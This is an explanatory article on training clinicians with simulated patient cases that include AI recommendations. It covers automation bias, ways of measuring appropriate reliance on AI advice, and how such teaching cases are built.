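# Training Clinicians with Simulated Cases That Include AI Recommendations

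## What a simulated case with AI advice is

Students and qualified clinicians have long practised on invented or reconstructed patients. Some of these practice cases now include a recommendation from an artificial intelligence (AI) system, which may be a diagnosis, a risk estimate or a suggested treatment. Clinicians may see similar recommendations in hospital software at work. The recommendation may be right or wrong, so the learner has to judge how far to trust it when deciding what to do for the patient.

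In an invented example, a 61-year-old woman comes to an emergency department after two days of breathlessness, with a sharp pain on the right side of her chest when she breathes in. Her temperature is 37.8°C, her heart rate is 112 and her oxygen saturation is 91%. The chest radiograph shows a faint shadow at the base of the right lung, and blood tests show mild inflammation. According to the examination note, her left calf is tender and 3 cm larger in circumference than the right. A panel on the screen shows an AI tool's output: pneumonia, 84% probability, start antibiotics.

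Pneumonia explains nearly every finding except the swollen, tender calf, which suggests a clot in a leg vein. Part of such a clot can travel to the lung and cause the same breathlessness, pain, mild fever and shadow on the radiograph. The learner prescribes antibiotics. The instructor then reveals that a scan found a clot in the lung, and asks her what she made of the calf and whether she had formed her own view before looking at the AI panel. Another student points out that the tool used the radiograph, vital signs and blood results but not the examination note, so it had no information about the leg. The group then discusses what to do when the AI's advice conflicts with a finding, including cases where an old knee injury explains the swelling and the AI is right.

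The description of the patient is a vignette, a short written case that ends in a decision the reader must make. The panel supplies the AI advice. The scan result is the ground truth, the answer an instructor can use to score both the learner and the AI. In other cases, the ground truth is a tissue diagnosis or the verdict of a group of experts. The wrong advice is a seeded error, one the designer included on purpose. A learner who rejected the advice and treated the woman for a clot would have made an override, which is any final decision, correct or not, that differs from the AI advice. The aim is appropriate reliance, which means following the advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

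The conversation after the case is called the debriefing. The *Healthcare Simulation Dictionary* (Lioce, Lopreiato and colleagues, 2025) describes one way to run it, called advocacy-inquiry. The instructor first states what she observed ("you prescribed antibiotics a few seconds after the panel appeared") and then asks the learner to explain the thinking behind it. Their answer helps her decide what to teach, because the same wrong prescription could come from a learner who saw the swollen calf and assumed that the AI had taken it into account, or from one who does not know that a swollen calf can be a sign of a clot and so needs a lesson on clots rather than on AI.

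### Case-based learning, simulation and decision support

The exercise is a form of case-based learning, an established method in the health professions. *A Review of the Outcomes of the Implementation of Case-Based Anatomy Learning* quotes a definition in which students prepare for practice "through the use of authentic clinical cases". Learners get a case, time to work on it, and a facilitator whose questions steer them towards an objective chosen in advance. Problem-based learning is similar but less structured. *Educating Future Nurses to Disrupt Disadvantage* (2026) gives a nursing example of each. In the case-based version, students interpret the signs of a deteriorating patient, set priorities and justify what they would do at once. In the problem-based version, they start from audit data showing that a hospital recognises sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) too late,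 and have to find out why. A case with AI advice needs the tighter structure of case-based learning because the designer must know beforehand what the right answer is and whether the AI gives it.

Clinical simulation is the broader practice of rehearsing care on something other than a real patient. *More Than Three Dozen New Definitions Included in Updated Healthcare Simulation Dictionary*, from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), describes it as a safe setting for testing new processes and building skills before working with patients. The "patient" may be a mannequin, an actor trained to play the part consistently (a standardized patient), a computer program (a virtual patient) or a page of text (a vignette). Vignettes are the simplest of these. Clinicians have no body to examine, but hundreds of them can work through the same case.

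Clinical decision support is software that helps a clinician make a decision about a particular patient. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI's effects on diagnostic reasoning, distinguishes it from ordinary instruments. A laboratory analyser supplies a number for the clinician to interpret, whereas decision support supplies an interpretation, which enters the clinician's deliberation directly. In the invented case, the oxygen saturation is a measurement and the 84% is a conclusion, although both appear on the same screen.

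### Automation bias

People given a ready-made conclusion may stop looking further. Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated output without enough scrutiny, even against contrary evidence. Researchers first described it in aviation, where computers had begun to calculate routes and diagnose faults as well as fly the aircraft. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996), from NASA's Ames Research Center, discussed the bias and possible countermeasures. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of highly automated aircraft fly simulated flights in which the bias could lead to errors. They attributed such errors to people using automated cues as a shortcut instead of searching and thinking vigilantly.

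*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, distinguishes two kinds of error. A commission error happens when someone follows an automated directive without checking it or despite evidence against it. An omission error happens when someone misses a problem because the automation failed to flag it. In one of her experiments, 80 undergraduates did a simulated flying task, half of them with an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The students with the aid knew that it could fail and that their gauges were always accurate. The aid gave six directives that the other instruments contradicted. Students followed an average of 3.92 of them, and only one student followed none. The aid also failed to announce six real events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these, compared with 0.18 for students who had no aid and had to watch the gauges themselves.

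The group with the aid still responded correctly to more of the 100 events overall (88.67 against 83.68), because the aid was usually right. Training students to ignore the aid altogether would therefore probably have made them do worse.

*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (2026) applies the same two errors to clinical work. The learner who prescribed antibiotics made a commission error by over-relying on the AI. If the panel had stayed blank and she had failed to think of a clot because no warning appeared, she would have made an omission error. To train against omission errors, a case designer would have to build a different case in which the AI misses something.

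### Other things that "AI" and "simulation" can mean

In the training discussed here, the AI's advice is part of what the learner must judge. Much of the literature on AI and simulation in medical education concerns other uses. Lioce and colleagues write in their dictionary's entry on AI that in healthcare simulation the term often refers to the programming behind the exercise, such as software that changes the simulated patient's condition in response to what the learner does. *Future Directions for Integrating Artificial Intelligence in Simulation-Based Healthcare Education*, a Society for Simulation in Healthcare white paper by Patel, Bajwa and colleagues, mostly discusses AI as a means of writing scenarios, running chatbots and automating feedback. It also suggests using simulation laboratories to create and test decision-support tools, but the purpose there is to evaluate the tool.

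*MedEasy* (Gao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model plays the patient, answering a student's questions from a prepared case record, while another component compares the student's work with criteria for that case. Such a system can make mistakes, for example by disclosing a symptom too early, but learning to spot these defects in the simulation would not help a doctor recognize a wrong diagnosis from hospital software.

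AI can also write the case. Bantidos, Dafli and colleagues (2026), in *Perceived Ratings of AI-Generated and Expert-Reviewed vs Clinician-Developed...*, randomly assigned each of 131 medical students one of two virtual heart patients. Clinicians had developed one, and the language model GPT-5 had generated the other under expert review. Students rated the GPT-5 case higher for realism and validity (4.11 against 3.81 on a five-point scale). With only one case of each kind, the difference may come from the particular cases rather than from who wrote them. Nobody told the students that an AI had written one of the cases, and the ratings don't measure how they would handle AI advice.

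Research that simulates the doctors themselves is easy to mistake for evidence about clinicians. In *AI-supported clinical decision-making*, Hofmann (2026) programmed 27 artificial agents, each with a fixed level of competence, certainty and trust in AI, and ran 10,000 decisions per agent in each scenario. The agents chose between two or three abstract options, with no patients. Some highly competent agents did worse when their trust in a weak AI was too high, but this doesn't show that real doctors over-rely on AI, because Hofmann chose the trust levels. An agent that is right nine times in ten must get worse if it defers to an AI that is right three times in ten.

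*SimClinician* (Cenacchi, Cao and Richards, 2025) reports that a confirmation step raised acceptance of AI suggestions by 23%, but the psychologists in the study were programs following rules that the researchers had written. Simulated clinicians like these can help to test an interface or refine a hypothesis before anyone recruits real ones, but they cannot show how real clinicians behave or whether practice changes that behavior.

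### Training cases and experimental cases

A case shown to real clinicians with AI advice can be used for research or for training. A researcher could measure how the advice affects behaviour by showing the breathless woman's case to 200 doctors, half of them with the AI advice and half without, and counting how many in each group prescribe only antibiotics. An instructor could use the same vignette, radiograph and panel to try to change how a class of residents handles such cases.

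The way a simulated case handles feedback usually shows whether it is meant for research or training. A researcher who wants to know how doctors ordinarily respond to AI advice withholds the correct answer, because learning that the AI was wrong in the first case could change what a doctor does in the second. An instructor reveals the answer to bring about that change. Sánchez's review reports that in a mammography experiment on automation bias, readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI's suggestions were incorrect. This is evidence of how readers respond to wrong advice, but it doesn't establish whether the same readers would do better after working through twenty such mammograms and discussing their mistakes.

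A study of training needs practice cases with feedback, followed by new cases without feedback to measure the result. Medical schools had software that worked this way by 1990.

### From expert systems to AI tools in clinical use

That software grew out of expert systems, programs that store specialists' knowledge as explicit rules or probabilities. One of them, MYCIN, used about 450 rules to give advice on infectious diseases. In a Stanford dissertation, Clancey (1979) set out to convert MYCIN into a teaching program called GUIDON.

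Clancey's *Use of MYCIN's Rules for Tutoring* describes GUIDON sessions, in which the student plays the consultant. The program gives the patient's age, sex, race and laboratory reports, and the student asks for whatever else seems relevant. In one sample session the patient has meningitis and serious burns. The student asks why the burns matter, and the program replies with the MYCIN rule that links burns to the bacterium *Pseudomonas*. When a student proposes a list of possible organisms, GUIDON compares it with the conclusions MYCIN reached from the same information and questions the student about the differences.

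Students could therefore inspect MYCIN's reasoning, but it also served as the answer key. GUIDON represented a student's knowledge as a subset of MYCIN's rules, with simple variations, so it had little ability to represent anything a student knew that MYCIN did not. Clancey also restricted the lessons to a library of more than 100 physician-approved cases, because an unusual case might be beyond MYCIN's expertise. Someone building cases with seeded errors would seek out those unusual cases. Even in familiar cases, MYCIN's rules obscured the diagnostic strategy that students were supposed to learn, so Clancey and Letsinger reorganised its knowledge in *NEOMYCIN*.

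Iliad, a program from the University of Utah, covered about 470 diagnoses in internal medicine and could advise on real patients or present simulated ones. *Iliad Training Enhances Medical Students' Diagnostic Skills* (Lincoln, Turner and colleagues, 1991) tested the simulator with 100 third-year students during a six-week hospital placement. Iliad gave feedback at each step of the work-up in training mode, but only recorded what the student did in test mode. The researchers randomly assigned students to practise on either common or uncommon diseases, then tested them all on both practised and unpractised diseases.

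For uncommon diseases, students got the final diagnosis wrong 10.9% of the time after practising on that disease and 21.7% of the time without practice. For common diseases, practice made no visible difference (6.0% wrong with it and 6.2% without), perhaps because the students already knew them. The benefit also seems to have been narrow. It appeared only in the second half of the trial, and each "practised" test case had the same diagnosis as the previous week's training case, with a different age, sex and opening complaint. A student's score on one case explained only about 6% of the variation in scores on another.

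Lincoln and colleagues also scored how closely students agreed with Iliad. At each step, they divided the probability Iliad assigned to the student's leading diagnosis by the probability it assigned to its own leading diagnosis. If Iliad's leading diagnosis was pneumonia at 0.50 and the student favoured chronic bronchitis, which Iliad put at 0.20, the student scored 40%. Disagreement could only lower the score, even if the student was right. The team's earlier statistical methods had produced overconfident diagnoses, and they saw a risk that such a program would lead trainees to settle on conclusions the evidence did not support. They responded by improving the program rather than teaching students to notice the overconfidence.

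Arbelaez Ossa, Rost and colleagues (2022), in *A smarter perspective*, proposed case-based learning built around AI tools already in clinical use. They doubted that adding programming and mathematical modelling to medical degrees, as others had suggested, would meet the need, and cited a German survey of curricula in which institutions most often asked for practical experience with AI. A class might study an image-recognition system for glaucoma, learning about both the disease and the software's limits. Another case might examine a risk score that was meant to predict patients' health needs but actually predicted their costs. The score underestimated how ill Black patients were because they had received less care and so cost less.

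The proposal has doctors compare their own reasoning with the AI's output and question the assumptions behind both. Sometimes the AI does better than the doctors. In one example, a system found features in knee radiographs that clinicians had overlooked and that correlated with more severe pain in Black patients. One hypothesis had attributed that pain to outside factors such as stress. The paper argues for this kind of teaching but reports no trial, and it leaves open how and when to run it. In its examples, a class discusses a tool, but unlike in the breathless woman's case, nobody has to choose a treatment while the tool's advice is on the screen.

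## Knowing when to follow and when to override

The learner should have overridden the panel in the breathless woman's case, but not in the version with the old knee injury. The learner can follow or reject the advice in either version, so there are four possible results.

| | Learner follows the advice | Learner rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
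| Advice is wrong | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

The table covers what the learner did with the advice, which doesn't always determine whether the patient got the right treatment. If there are only two options, rejecting the wrong one leaves the right one, but most clinical decisions have more than two. A learner could correctly reject the AI's diagnosis of pneumonia and then wrongly treat the woman for heart failure.

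*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) gives an extreme example in which two imaginary people, Avery and Blake, sort images into 1,000 classes with an AI whose explanations always let them tell whether it is right. Both have near-perfect reliance, yet Avery's expected accuracy is 82% and Blake's is 55%. The gap can only come from the images the AI gets wrong, which each has to classify alone.

### Why override rates and trust scores fall short

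How often clinicians override the AI is the easiest thing to count, but Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) show in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that people with the same override rate can make decisions of very different quality. Suppose the AI is right on seven of ten yes-or-no decisions, and a clinician overrides it on three, a rate of 30%. If she overrides the three wrong recommendations, she gets all ten decisions right. If she overrides three correct ones, she gets four right.

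A clinician who overrides 30% of the recommendations at random can expect to be right 58% of the time, which is worse than the 70% she would get by never overriding. Matching the override rate to the AI's error rate helps only if she overrides the recommendations that are wrong.

Final accuracy can be just as misleading. Schoeffer and colleagues describe two hypothetical interventions that both raise accuracy from 50% to 60% with this AI. After the first, people follow only 30% of the recommendations, all of them correct. After the second, they follow 90%, and every override is a mistake. An evaluation that reported only accuracy would rate two such courses as equal, even though graduates of the second would no longer catch any of the AI's errors.

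Questionnaires about trust have a different problem, which is that they measure an attitude, while reliance is something a person does. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, point out that someone may distrust a bank adviser and still decide that the advice is the best option, or trust an adviser in general and reject one particular suggestion. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a moderate correlation (0.425) between people's scores on a trust scale and their tendency to follow an AI's recommendations, so the scores accounted for about 18% of the variation. Even if the correlation were perfect, the questionnaire wouldn't measure the skill, because it would only predict how often people follow the AI.

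*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance and concluded that impressions such as trust and confidence do not necessarily show whether people rely on AI appropriately. Twenty of those experiments used lay people rather than specialists. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) covered 45 studies with at least 30 health professionals each. Where researchers measured what clinicians did with the advice, they most often counted agreement with the AI. Only five of the 45 measured attitudes, actions and performance together.

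Clinicians can also rate a model as more reliable without understanding it any better. In *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management* (Hussain, Lam and colleagues, 2024), 32 physicians chose treatments for 12 invented patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. The physicians rated a prediction model as more reliable after viewing information about its quality, but most could not describe the validation procedures they had just looked at.

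### Scoring right and wrong advice separately

A more useful approach is to score the clinician separately on the cases where the advice is right and the cases where it is wrong. Let p be the share of advice that is right, a the clinician's accuracy when the advice is right, and r the clinician's accuracy when it is wrong. Then:

accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × r

Suppose a trusting clinician accepts 95% of the AI's correct advice (a = 0.95) and rejects 40% of its incorrect advice (r = 0.40). A sceptical colleague accepts 85% of the correct advice (a = 0.85) and rejects 70% of the incorrect advice (r = 0.70). Which of them performs better depends on how often the AI is right.

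| Share of advice that is right (p) | Trusting clinician | Sceptical clinician |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 89.5% | 83.5% |
| 0.75 | 81.25% | 81.25% |
| 0.50 | 67.5% | 77.5% |

Training should therefore not teach general scepticism. The sceptic is 30 percentage points more accurate than her colleague when the AI is wrong, but 10 points less accurate when it is right. If the AI is right in a proportion p of cases, her scepticism improves overall accuracy only when the gain divided by the loss is greater than p / (1 − p). Here the gain is three times the loss, so the two clinicians are equally accurate overall when p is 0.75. If the AI is right nine times in ten, a sceptic must gain more than nine points on wrong advice for each point she loses on right advice to be more accurate overall.

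A clinician with a = 0.95 and r = 0.70 would beat both of them at any error rate, scoring 92.5% when p is 0.90 and 82.5% when it is 0.50. She does this by noticing which recommendations to doubt. A training programme should try to raise r without lowering a, and its evaluation should report both. If half the advice in the test cases is wrong, overall accuracy will favour a course that merely makes people suspicious, even if its graduates then do worse with a good tool on the ward. (Choosing the error rate is part of building the cases.)

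*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows with real data why following correct advice and overriding wrong advice need separate figures. Adding explanations to AI advice raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but there was no sign that people caught more errors. When the advice was wrong, they correctly overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

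The formula counts every mistake equally, although missing a clot in the lung is usually worse than giving a few days of unnecessary antibiotics. It also treats a and r as fixed, but people may adapt to the tool. Schoeffer and colleagues cite an experiment in which people over-relied on highly skilled AI agents and under-relied on less skilled ones. Neither a nor r isolates the effect of the advice, because a specialist who would have recognised the clot without AI will have a high r even if she ignores the panel.

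### Measures that use the first answer

Researchers can find out how AI advice changes a decision by asking for the decision before showing the advice and again afterwards. Schemmer and colleagues based two measures on this design, both using only the cases where exactly one of the first answer and the advice is correct.

- Relative AI reliance starts from the cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right. It is the share of these in which the person switched to the right answer.
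- Relative self-reliance starts from the cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong. It is the share of these in which the person kept the right answer.

A learner's relative self-reliance falls if she first writes "clot", which is correct, but changes to "pneumonia" after seeing the AI panel's wrong suggestion. Her relative AI reliance rises if she first writes "pneumonia" and then switches when the AI correctly suggests a clot. A perfect score on each measure is 100%.

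Schemmer and colleagues tested the measures with 200 people recruited online, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The AI was wrong on half of the 16 reviews each person saw. Without explanations, relative AI reliance was 29.6% and relative self-reliance was 71.9%. The researchers took the self-reliance figure as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice.

That reading looks too generous. People switched away from 29.6% of their wrong answers, so they kept the other 70.4%. They stuck with their first answer about seven times in ten whether it was right or wrong. When the AI also highlighted the words behind its verdict, they kept 69.5% of their right answers and 61.1% of their wrong ones, so they were at least more likely to keep an answer when it was right. The two scores here are the share of right answers kept and the share of wrong answers changed. In a two-option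 task like this one, they add up to 100% for somebody who keeps first answers at a fixed rate regardless of the case. Neither score means much alone, because only the amount by which their total exceeds 100% suggests discernment.

Both measures also drop every case in which the first answer and the advice agree. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that nobody can infer reliance from such cases, since the person might have given the same final answer anyway. But dropping them leaves out a dangerous situation, in which a learner thinks of pneumonia, sees the same diagnosis on the panel and stops looking, when she might have reconsidered without the advice.

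Researchers don't agree on how to classify reliance on AI advice. Raees and Papangelis compare three schemes, each based on a person's first answer, the AI's advice and the person's final answer. When all three are wrong, the case is over-reliance under one scheme and "detrimental reliance" under another, while Schemmer's scheme excludes it. Two studies could therefore report different amounts of over-reliance for the same behaviour.

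Relative AI reliance is hard to measure in practice because few cases count toward it. If a clinician who is right 80% of the time unaided takes a 20-case test with wrong advice in ten cases, she will probably start with a wrong answer in only about two of the ten cases where the AI is right. Her relative AI reliance is then calculated from those two decisions.

Asking clinicians for a first answer may also change how they respond to the AI's advice. Schoeffer and colleagues warn that people may anchor on their first guess, and that in many real decisions people don't give a separate answer before the AI's output appears. The scores may therefore reflect more deliberate work than clinicians do when the output is already on the screen. Measuring a and r with the advice visible from the start avoids this problem, but requires a comparison group without AI to show what the advice contributed.

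### Treatment with no agreed right answer

All these measures assume that someone knows the right answer. In sepsis, doctors often decide whether to give more intravenous fluid, more vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure), both or neither. Experts disagree about these decisions, and often no one can know afterwards what another choice would have done for that patient.

Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, gave 24 intensive care clinicians four simulated cases with AI treatment advice, based on real patient records. The advice came from a model trained on records of 18,143 patients. It assigned each patient to one of 750 states and chose among 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. The researchers looked for moments when the model's advice differed from what clinicians had usually done for similar patients. Participants thought aloud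 as they decided whether to increase, reduce or maintain each treatment.

Since they had no ground truth, the researchers compared each decision with three reference points: the AI's advice, the treatment the real patient had received, and the majority choice of the attending physicians who saw the case without AI. These could conflict. For a 63-year-old woman with low blood pressure, the AI advised more fluid and no change in vasopressor, and most of the attending physicians agreed. The clinicians who treated the real patient had left the fluid unchanged and increased the vasopressor. A participant who followed the AI therefore showed appropriate reliance when judged against the attending physicians' choice, but over-reliance when judged against the real treatment.

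The two-by-two table doesn't cover everything the participants did. Some ignored the AI in every decision, and some accepted at least part of its advice every time. Others accepted or rejected each recommendation as a whole. A fourth group, whose behaviour the researchers called negotiation, weighed the parts of a recommendation separately and chose which to follow, adjust or delay. Clinicians rated recommendations 0.83 points more useful on a seven-point scale when they included an explanation of the model's reasoning than when they were plain text, but the explanation did not appear to change how often clinicians' choices matched the advice. Because the study used four cases selected for disagreement, it can't establish how common each pattern is in ordinary work.

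Cases like these can still be useful for teaching if the instructor accepts a range of treatments and assesses the learner's reasoning. One of the four patients was a 74-year-old man with heart failure, for whom extra fluid can be dangerous. The AI advised more fluid, and most of the attending physicians chose it too. A learner who made the same decision without mentioning his heart failure could still deserve criticism.

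### Partly right advice and right answers for wrong reasons

Wrong advice can also be useful. *Over-Relying on Reliance* (Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) objects to studies that make clinicians either accept or reject an AI's output. An incorrect diagnosis may still prompt a test or an early follow-up appointment that helps the patient. In the breathless woman's case, a learner might provisionally accept pneumonia, start antibiotics and order a scan because her oxygen level worries him. If the scan then finds the clot, scoring only his first diagnosis would miss his best decision, which was to order the scan. The paper suggests having clinicians write their diagnosis in their own words, as they would for a real patient, and measuring the wider task as well as the part the AI performs.

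A designer can still use the two-by-two table by breaking a recommendation into parts, such as the diagnosis, the drug and the next test, and scoring each one. That takes more work, and the parts are not independent, since a wrong diagnosis makes a wrong drug more likely.

Conversely, a student can make a correct decision without skill. A student who rejects every AI recommendation on principle will reject "pneumonia" in the clot case and get full marks. *In Search of Verifiability* recommends grading reliance by strategy (whether following the advice was sensible given what the person could know at the time) rather than by outcome (whether the advice turned out to be right). By that standard, a clinician may sensibly follow advice that later proves wrong, if nothing in the case gave reason to doubt it.

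A pair of matched cases can help show whether students use clinical findings to judge AI advice. Students first see a woman with an unexplained swollen calf and, some time later, a patient with the same panel output whose calf swelling comes from an old knee injury. A student who distrusts AI will reject the advice both times, and one who defers to it will accept it both times. A student who considers the cause of the swelling will change her answer. A lucky guesser may also do so on a single pair, but the debriefing can catch some guessers.

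*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier evidence that agreeing with an AI's conclusion can make people less likely to scrutinize its reasoning. Learners may do the same, so an instructor could include a case in which the AI's diagnosis is right but its explanation cites a finding the patient doesn't have.

### When the AI is more accurate than the clinician

In the worked example, the AI was right 90% of the time, so a clinician who followed every recommendation would have scored 90%. The trusting clinician scored 89.5% and the sceptic 83.5%, both below that baseline. The clinician with a = 0.95 and r = 0.70 scored 92.5%, which was 2.5 percentage points above it.

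The more accurate the AI, the harder it is for a clinician to improve on it. When an AI is right 95% of the time, a clinician who corrects every one of its errors will still do worse than the AI alone if she rejects more than about one in 19 of its correct recommendations. Medical Economics describes an essay in the medical journal JAMA which suggests that, where AI alone is consistently better than humans alone, it also does better than the two together.

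Whether the clinician can do better depends partly on what kind of errors the AI makes. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish random errors, which have no pattern a person could detect, from systematic ones. If all the errors are random, a person who cares only about accuracy should always follow an AI that is better on average and never follow one that is worse. Judging case by case makes sense only if something in the case points to the error, as the swollen calf does in the clot case. A case with a seeded error and no clue would teach learners to reject good tools at random.

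Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that the usual definition of appropriate reliance produces contradictions when the AI performs better than the clinician. If a clinician working with an AI does better than she would alone but worse than the AI would alone, she seems to be relying on it too little. But counting her mistakes case by case may show that most came from accepting wrong advice, which suggests that she relies on it too much. They propose measuring how often she follows the AI when the two disagree, which they call the reliance level, and comparing it with the level that an ideal decision-maker would choose using the same information.

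They then split the lost performance into two parts. Suppose a clinician and an AI disagree on 100 yes-or-no decisions, that the AI is right in 80 of them, and that the case material has enough clues to spot all 20 of its errors. An ideal decision-maker would get all 100 right. The clinician follows the AI 60 times and is right in 50 of those cases. She rejects its recommendation in the other 40 and is right in 10, so she gets 60 decisions right in total.

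Because she followed only 60 recommendations, her best possible score was 80, which she would have reached if all 60 had been right. The drop from 100 to 80 comes from following too seldom, and the further drop from 80 to 60 comes from following in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues suggest different remedies for problems like these. Someone who is mistaken about the AI's accuracy might need to see its test results. Someone who knows its accuracy but misjudges individual cases might need a stronger reason to think each one through, or a better display of the information. An instructor could not tell from a single over-reliance rate which lesson to give.

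The method needs the clinician's own answer to each case. It also needs enough data to estimate how much the available information reveals, since the ideal decision-maker's score depends on that estimate. A class of 15 residents doing ten cases each won't provide enough data.

### Is automation bias a separate problem?

Researchers often call it automation bias when a doctor follows wrong AI advice. Jackson and colleagues found two studies that measured agreement with incorrect recommendations and called it "overreliance" or "automation bias." But automation bias means too little scrutiny, which is only one possible reason for following wrong advice. A doctor who examines the evidence carefully and still agrees with the AI's wrong diagnosis has over-relied on the AI without showing automation bias.

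In a critique of a trial of physicians using AI advice, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu make a related objection, arguing that the harm from wrong AI advice resembles the known harm from any inaccurate information. A referral letter with a diagnosis of "pneumonia" might have the same effect as the panel and lead a doctor to overlook the swollen calf. If so, the doctor's mistake has little to do with automation. In separate work that *Human AI Dyads Need New Evaluation Models* summarises, Rodman and Zwaan propose asking whether a clinician and an AI together reason better than the clinician alone.

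To test the two explanations, researchers could give clinicians the same cases with the same wrong suggestion, randomly attributed to either an AI or a colleague with the same track record. A control group would get no suggestion. If inaccurate information causes errors regardless of its source, both groups with a suggestion should do worse than the control group by about the same amount. If people defer to machines in particular, the AI group should do worse than the colleague group and check less, for example by opening the original scan less often.

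The existing evidence does not settle the matter. Hussain and colleagues showed physicians results from a simulated clinical trial and forecasts from a prediction model. When the two conflicted, most physicians moved towards the treatment the model favoured, often before seeing anything about how the model had been trained or tested. Hussain and colleagues interpret this as a sign of automation bias, but no group got the same conflicting forecast from a human expert for comparison. In eight of the 12 cases, the patient also did not meet the trial's entry criteria, which is a fair reason to give the trial less weight.

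Jackson and colleagues cite two studies in which clinicians who viewed AI negatively accepted advice more readily when told it came from a human. This suggests that labeling advice as AI-generated does not always give it more authority. The finding does not show how the label affects clinicians who like AI, or how carefully either group checks wrong advice.

Omission errors may be more likely to reveal an effect specific to automation. When the aid in Skitka's flying task gave no alert and students missed an event, they had no false statement to believe. Arguably, though, the absence of a warning is itself information, since it implies that nothing is wrong. A trial could test whether these errors are specific to automation by telling some participants that a human colleague was watching the gauges for them.

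If wrong AI advice misleads people in the same way as any other wrong suggestion, students need practice in testing conclusions they are given, and a misleading referral letter could serve as well as an AI panel. If people defer more to machines, students also need practice with machines, including silent failures. Both could be partly true. Even if AI advice misleads in the same way as other advice, it helps to know how a particular source tends to fail. A doctor who wrote a poor referral letter may have examined the leg, whereas the AI in the clot case had no information about it.

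### Why "trust" is too small a word

McGrath, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *AI-PACE*, propose a framework for teaching about AI from the start of medical school through established practice. It covers knowledge, practical skills and attitudes, and spreads the teaching across existing courses instead of confining it to a short workshop. They based it on a review of 23 articles about medical training in the United States and have not tested whether doctors taught this way make better decisions.

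Some argue that describing the goal as "trust" understates what clinicians have to learn. Clinicians should assess an AI's output as they would a junior colleague's work, which requires knowing where the tool is likely to fail. Their example is that language models summarise well but struggle to draw qualitative meaning from what patients say about themselves. A student who has learned this would check a summary of a patient's account against the original, however reliable the tool is at other tasks.

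The comparison with a junior colleague fits some tools better than others. A consultant can usually correct a junior doctor because she knows more medicine. A second-year student may be much worse at diagnosis than an accurate diagnostic system, and if she treats it as her junior, she may reject advice she ought to take. She can still contribute information that the system was never given, such as the circumference of the patient's calf.

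McGrath and colleagues add that teachers must judge both whether the AI's output deserves trust and whether the trainee has enough clinical judgement to assess it.

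## How the cases are built

The designer starts by choosing the decision the trainee will make, because her ability to assess the AI's output depends on it. In *Using Clinical Simulation to Evaluate AI-Enabled Decision Support*, Lyell, Lustig and colleagues recommend a decision that the trainee would have the authority to make at work. A radiologist reports the findings on a chest X-ray, while a general physician uses the same X-ray to reach a diagnosis and a plan. The trainee should also have her usual information and tools, such as the patient's main complaint and software for enlarging the image.

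The decision in each case should be hard enough for advice to matter, but one the learner can make without it. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave radiology residents 15 breast-imaging cases to place on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer. Even when the AI's risk estimate was right, residents in their first three years put only 44% of the malignant cases in the correct category. A resident who can't yet classify a lesion has little basis for rejecting a wrong estimate, so a deliberate error in the AI's advice would mostly test her knowledge of breast disease. A designer can find out early whether the cases are too hard by trying them on a few learners without AI advice.

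### Establishing the right answer

The correct answer to a case is most reliable when a later event confirms it, and real patient records often include such an event. They also reflect the incomplete information and distractions of ordinary practice, which is why *First, do NOHARM* (2025) tested AI systems on real electronic consultations, in which doctors write to a specialist for advice. But privacy rules and the cost of preparing records limit the supply of real teaching cases, as *Pedagogical Efficacy of LLM-Generated Synthetic Data Versus Real-World Clinical Records* points out.

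When a treatment decision has no agreed right answer, a panel can score every option before anyone takes the test, though the scores are still opinions. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) asked five experienced intensive care physicians to rate every treatment available for six sepsis patients. Each patient had 14 to 16 options, which the panel rated from 1 (most likely to harm) to 7 (most likely to help). The researchers counted the top-rated options as optimal, one to four per patient. The panel did not see the AI's output, which was sensible because advice can sway experts as well as learners.

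When a patient is invented, no later event can confirm the right answer. For the breast-imaging cases, two radiologists chose each patient's age and diagnostic category, had ChatGPT write a case to fit, and then agreed on the right answer. Both knew the intended category when they reviewed the text. Having a third radiologist classify each case without knowing the intended category would have been a stricter test.

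### Real output or scripted advice

The designer can run a real AI system on the cases and save its output, or write the advice herself. If she writes the advice and presents it as a computer's, researchers call this a "Wizard of Oz" design.

Lyell and colleagues wrote two sets of advice for each of nine patients with chest X-rays. One set identified findings related to the true diagnosis, and the other listed plausible findings that weren't there. Each of 34 medical students received correct advice on three cases, incorrect advice on three and none on three, with the cases allocated at random. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues used two questionnaires so that, for each case, some residents saw a correct estimate and others saw an incorrect one. Since both groups see the same patient, a difference between their answers suggests an effect of the advice rather than the difficulty of the case.

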